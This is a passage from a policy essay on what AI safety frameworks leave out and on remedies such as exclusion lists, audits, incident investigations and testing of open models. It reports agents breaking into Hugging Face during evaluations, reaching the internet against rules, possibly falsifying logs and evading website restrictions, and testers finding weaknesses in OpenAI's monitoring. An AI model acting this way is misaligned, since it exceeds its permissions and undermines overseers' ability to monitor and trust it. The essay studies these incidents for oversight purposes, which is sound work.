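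The paper argues that AI companies have adopted this tradition's vocabulary without its substance. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. AI companies use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a failure rate or setting.

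Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, rather than applying a single test to all vehicles. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify military targets. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, for looking at broad capabilities instead of applying established defence methods. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which published few details of how it would test systems.

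The paper also warns that commercial and military models are not properly separated, so an attacker who tampers with a commercial model or its training data might compromise a military system built on it.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about method is strong, because a general test cannot establish that a model is safe for a specific military task. Their claim that standards are falling has less support. They compare terms and procedures, but do not identify a military accident that an older standard would have prevented. The Pentagon's tests of Claude used prompts based on real applications, which sounds closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West recommend than to the benchmarks they criticise. Their view that concerns about models acting autonomously are largely speculative is harder to defend after the agent incidents of 2026.

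### The case for separate military rules

The need for secrecy is the most obvious reason to treat military AI differently. An enemy could learn from a published test which vehicles a targeting model fails to recognise, or how to deceive it. This risk justifies hiding the details of a test, but it is a weaker reason to hide whether a threshold exists or how many accidents have occurred. Waiver notices to Congress show that the Pentagon can report to overseers without telling the public.

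Defenders of the Pentagon also stress command responsibility, since officers answer for their decisions under military law and elected leaders answer for the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

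According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. If so, the arrangement could have been unworkable in combat. This is a good argument against giving a supplier a veto during an operation. It is a much weaker argument against independent testing beforehand, which leaves the final decision with the commander.

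Armed forces also have far more experience than AI companies in managing lethal technology. The Department of Defense requires extensive testing and review of all weapons, plus senior review of some autonomous ones, so a second set of rules could duplicate that work. But much of this experience is with single-purpose systems. A general-purpose model can fail in many more ways, and uses that do not involve a weapon may get less scrutiny.

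The last argument is that if China fields a useful system while the United States is still testing its own, the delay could lead to deaths or weaken deterrence. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that unreliable AI could also put the United States at a disadvantage, by causing military mistakes and giving adversaries new weaknesses to exploit. Both risks are real. Weighing them requires evidence on how many serious faults extra testing finds and how much delay it causes, which the Pentagon has not published.

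### What the missing evidence supports

Researchers have not filled the gap. The report by Qiao and colleagues had contributors from universities, companies and public bodies in several countries. It calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but excludes them "in keeping with its research focus". Its sources include public incident records and published safety evaluations, which would contain little about classified systems. The report ranks crime, threats to reliable information and failures of critical systems among the most pressing concerns, but the ranking covers only civilian settings, so it is not evidence that military risks are smaller.

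Military use of AI could cause great harm. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude could be deployed to identify a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch a strike. If many units relied on the same model, a single flaw could cause the same mistake in many places at once. The worst outcomes, such as escalation between nuclear powers, would far exceed the severity thresholds in civilian frameworks. But some military use is probably routine work, such as summarising documents, where most errors would do little damage. The share of such work is unknown.

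The absence of known disasters is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance AI has already caused a serious military accident, and a 10% chance the public would hear about it if it had. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 18% (0.18 ÷ 0.98). If the chance of the public hearing about it were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.82).

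Nobody outside government has a sound basis for either the 20% or the 10%, so the available evidence cannot support any estimate of the military share of severe AI risk. Secrecy isn't evidence of hidden accidents either, because an armed force with a perfect safety record would have many of the same reasons to classify its test results.

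## Proposed remedies and their costs

Proposals for dealing with exclusions range from publishing a list of what is excluded, which would cost a company very little, to giving a state the power to shut down a model.

### A published list of exclusions

Each company could publish a list of what its framework leaves out, with the reason for each exclusion, the person responsible, any other rule that covers the risk and a date for reviewing the decision. SaferAI already scores companies on their reasons. The person responsible and the review date matter too, because an exclusion that nobody is responsible for can stay in place long after the reason for it no longer holds.

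The following entry is an illustration for an imaginary developer. It deals with internal evaluation runs, the setting of the Hugging Face attack.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Tests of hacking ability before release, with tools available and the usual filters off. The company's safeguards against misalignment begin at large-scale internal use, so they do not apply to these runs. |
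| Reason | Filters would hide what the model can do. The test network is sealed, so an agent cannot reach anyone outside. |
| Owner | The head of security, who can stop any run. |
| Other rules | Computer-crime law may apply if an agent breaks into someone else's system. The company knows of no rule that requires it to monitor the runs before that happens. |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or within two days if an agent reaches the internet, agents exchange messages or a contractor takes over the runs. |

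The reason depends on the network being sealed, which someone can check. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Under an entry like this one, that would have forced a review about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewer might still have let the tests continue, as the responders did after the alarm on 27 June, but a named person with the authority to stop the tests would have made the decision.

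Judging by SaferAI's scores, none of the twelve companies it reviewed had published anything this complete.

A public list of exclusions might help attackers. If Anthropic had announced that its biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms, roughly 50,000 people would have learned where they could ask about such weapons without the filters. But an attacker learns little from knowing that a framework has no threshold for manipulation, since anyone can try to get a chatbot to write propaganda. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, addresses the same problem in reports on internal models by proposing that most of the information about insider threats go to regulators in confidence. A list of exclusions could likewise give the reasons and review dates publicly and keep the technical details in a confidential annex.

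A company can list only the exclusions it knows about, however, and Anthropic apparently did not know that those filters were off.

### Searching for unlisted risks and reviewing scope

In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed list of dangers, and someone then decides whether anything they found belongs in the framework. SaferAI wants companies to commit to doing this before release, but hardly any do. METR has tried a version of it on the agents that companies use internally. METR reports that it set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to finding a way to mimic sunlight.

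Such a search has no pass mark. If testers spend a month with a model and find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have looked in the wrong places. The results are therefore a poor basis for approving a release, though they are useful for deciding what to test properly next.

A search also achieves little if the framework can't change in response. METR found in its survey that companies commonly say they will update their frameworks periodically, but models can change faster than the frameworks do, as OpenAI found with Astra. A company could instead commit to reviewing its framework's scope after particular events, such as a serious incident, a new kind of agent or a test result just below a threshold.

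Laws could have similar triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from experts, recommended thresholds that adapt over time, according to Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. California now reviews SB 53's definitions every year. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the law's compute threshold would justify an immediate review.

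Developers can reasonably object that they cannot plan if the rules may change at any time. A trigger for reviewing scope could therefore require a published decision within, say, 60 days and leave the existing rule in force until then. The trigger would not guarantee a broader scope, since the reviewers could decide to narrow it.

### Assessing companies as well as releases

Reviews at release miss models that a company never releases, and come late for models it uses internally first. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. They propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use is safe. Developers would have less work because the report is designed to satisfy the rules of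 California, New York and the EU together, and could usually concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover some internal models. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 edition and published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*.

In METR's pilot earlier in the year, outsiders wrote the assessment themselves. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, then a public one. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information but had no right to approve the public report.

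A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked the findings and withdrew. METR acknowledges its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

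*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, calls on Congress to require assessments of this kind. If they were required by law, companies could no longer quietly withdraw, and the assessor would depend less on their goodwill.

It would also give more secrets to outsiders, who may be easier to attack than the companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Outside access also has clear benefits. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. It is better for testers to find these weaknesses than for a misaligned model to find them, so the added security risk seems worthwhile if assessors have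 to meet strict security standards.

### California's plans for audits and standards

California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that, according to the California Legislature, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. SB 53 originally included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

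Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 provide for AI auditors but do not require anyone to use them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 sets up state-approved verification organisations, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029. A developer that chooses an audit under SB 813 can cite it in court if sued over harm, but the audit does not settle the case.

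The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed later that month, and the recommendations it called for came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

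The plan would bring training, testing and internal use much more firmly into scope. Its weakest point is the phrase "all AI companies", which, read literally, includes a three-person business with a scheduling app. The shutdown power would work on a model that a company runs on its own servers but not on downloaded copies, and a mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals rely on.

None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. But as Moses notes, California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, and an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner.

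Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published eight days before the governor's plan. They support SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and government checks their claims. They worry that premature rules would entrench methods that don't work, but also that delay could leave society exposed. They recommend that California improve its ability to evaluate AI, ensure that officials get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the challenge of recursive self-improvement. They also consider the choice of which companies to cover one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

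Their caution makes sense for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, but less sense for sealing test networks or monitoring agents that use tools, because the incidents of 2026 have already shown what goes wrong. California could set standards for these two measures now and leave the rest to companies until the evidence improves.

Either approach needs auditors, who may overlook whatever is excluded from the rule they audit against. A California Assembly analysis of an auditor bill distinguishes minimum standards, which concern whether a model meets California law, from advanced standards, which concern whether it substantially exceeds the minimum. A company could pass an audit against SB 53 without anyone examining the catastrophic risks of a model just below the law's compute threshold.

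Auditors with the right skills are also scarce, and AI companies want to hire the same people. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. But another writer now works for the state office that receives incident reports.

### Compulsory investigation of incidents

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents in which agents defy human intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix addressed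 the cause. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months. METR had documented 44 incidents by May. At two months each, a single team would need more than seven years to investigate them all. Full investigations therefore have to be rare, and other serious cases would get a quicker inquiry into the basic facts.

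OpenAI's invitation to METR and Redwood was a partial trial, but the company chose the dates and limited the questions. Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs requested in an earlier letter. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) had already urged Congress to open its own investigation and consider independent oversight of how companies develop and test models.

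Even an investigator with legal powers would need evidence to examine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools among the information that can explain an incident, and recommends rules on what developers should keep for investigators. Records can be deleted, as when OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board before the Hugging Face attack, and agents can also falsify them. METR therefore recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

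Compulsory investigations could make companies less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records, and another company might avoid such a search if every discovery led to months of investigation. A law could require companies to search, and punish them more heavily for concealing an incident than for having one. US aviation offers a useful precedent, because the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to provide evidence after an accident, but the law keeps its reports out of damages suits, so companies have less reason to resist its conclusions.

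Outsiders can detect some incidents without a company's help, including ones the company has missed or kept quiet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* tracks agents' activity on the public internet. In October it reported that several models, including Grok 4.5, had tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs, though it did not establish that any had succeeded. Public traces may not show who was responsible, however. In another case that month, *Incident Investigations* could not identify the model or its operator.

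At the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability doesn't depend on a list of risks, so it could cover harms that every framework leaves out. But a company discounts damages it could never afford to pay, and few could pay for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for prevention, though a useful addition to it, particularly for smaller accidents.

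### Confidential review of classified uses

Public investigators can't examine classified systems, so military and intelligence uses need a separate arrangement. Inspectors with security clearances could see the test results, the accident reports and the standard a model had to meet. They could then publish only how many systems they reviewed and how many serious accidents they found.

The Pentagon must report waivers of its weapons review. Congress could also extend that duty to serious accidents and to AI uses that don't involve a weapon, such as intelligence analysis.

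Secrecy is a weak objection to review by people with clearances. A more serious one is that outsiders cannot check the reviewers, who may depend on the armed forces for information and technical advice. Even so, a count of accidents from someone with access would be much better evidence than the public has now.

### Duties for modified and open models

A law could require developers to run worst-case fine-tuning tests, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and get an outside review before they release the weights of the most capable open models. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and recommended changes. The tests and review would be expensive, but the expense would fall only on developers that can already afford to train such models.

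After a model is released, duties on those who modify it can mainly prevent accidents. The experiments on ordinary fine-tuning suggest requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public to repeat a standard set of safety tests. With 330 harmful requests, as in the study by Qi and colleagues, and 1,000 tokens per answer at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $3.30, plus the cost of grading them. Almost any business could afford this, and unlike the EU's test, the requirement would apply regardless of how much computing the modification used. Such a short test would miss some problems, because a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse harmful requests.

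People who build their own versions of a model also need information from its original developer. CalMatters reported that the experts advising California proposed, in a 2025 draft, encouraging companies to tell them about the model's risks and vulnerabilities. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to consider the risk of severe harm from derivatives of their models. That requirement is reasonable for changes a developer can anticipate and test, but unlimited responsibility for every later copy would probably end open release of powerful models.

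None of these duties would stop an attacker who retrains a downloaded model in private, and a national government has little control over developers abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If open models from abroad stay that close behind, strict rules on American ones might gain only a few months. That time could be valuable for fixing software flaws but would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare.

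### The case for a narrow scope

Broader rules burden small developers most. If a new duty cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 20% at one with $10 million. The smaller company might close or sell itself to a larger rival, which would leave fewer companies in control of powerful AI. California's proposed standards for all AI companies could have this effect unless the state adjusts the duties to what a company's models can do.

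A broad framework can also leave too few experts for each risk. A company with 20 test designers could assign five to each of four risks, but fewer than one to each of 24. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, at least one will occur in about 19% of assessments with four tests (1 − 0.95^4) and about 71% of assessments with 24 tests. Staff who see false alarms that often may start to ignore real ones.

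Tests that don't measure what they are supposed to are worse still, because a company can cite a good score as proof of safety. A company that admits in its framework that it has no valid test for manipulation is more honest than one that sets a threshold nobody can measure.

These are strong arguments against giving every known risk its own threshold and every developer the same duties. They barely apply to the list of exclusions, which takes little effort and isn't meant to measure anything. Open-ended testing is still justified as a way to choose future tests, and event-based reviews of scope are still justified if the old rule stays in force until reviewers decide.

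Company-wide assessment and compulsory incident investigation are expensive, but only a few companies run the most capable models internally, so governments can require both without burdening small developers. Both need assessors who can keep sensitive information secure, and only severe incidents should trigger a full investigation. The need for secrecy doesn't rule out confidential military review, but the value of that review depends on how independent the reviewers are.

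For open models, the remedy with the strongest case is testing altered versions before release, because the developer can't recall the model afterwards. A short test for businesses that modify models is a small enough burden to be justified as protection against accidents. Attackers would ignore heavier duties on everyone who modifies a model, so the burden would fall mostly on people who mean no harm.
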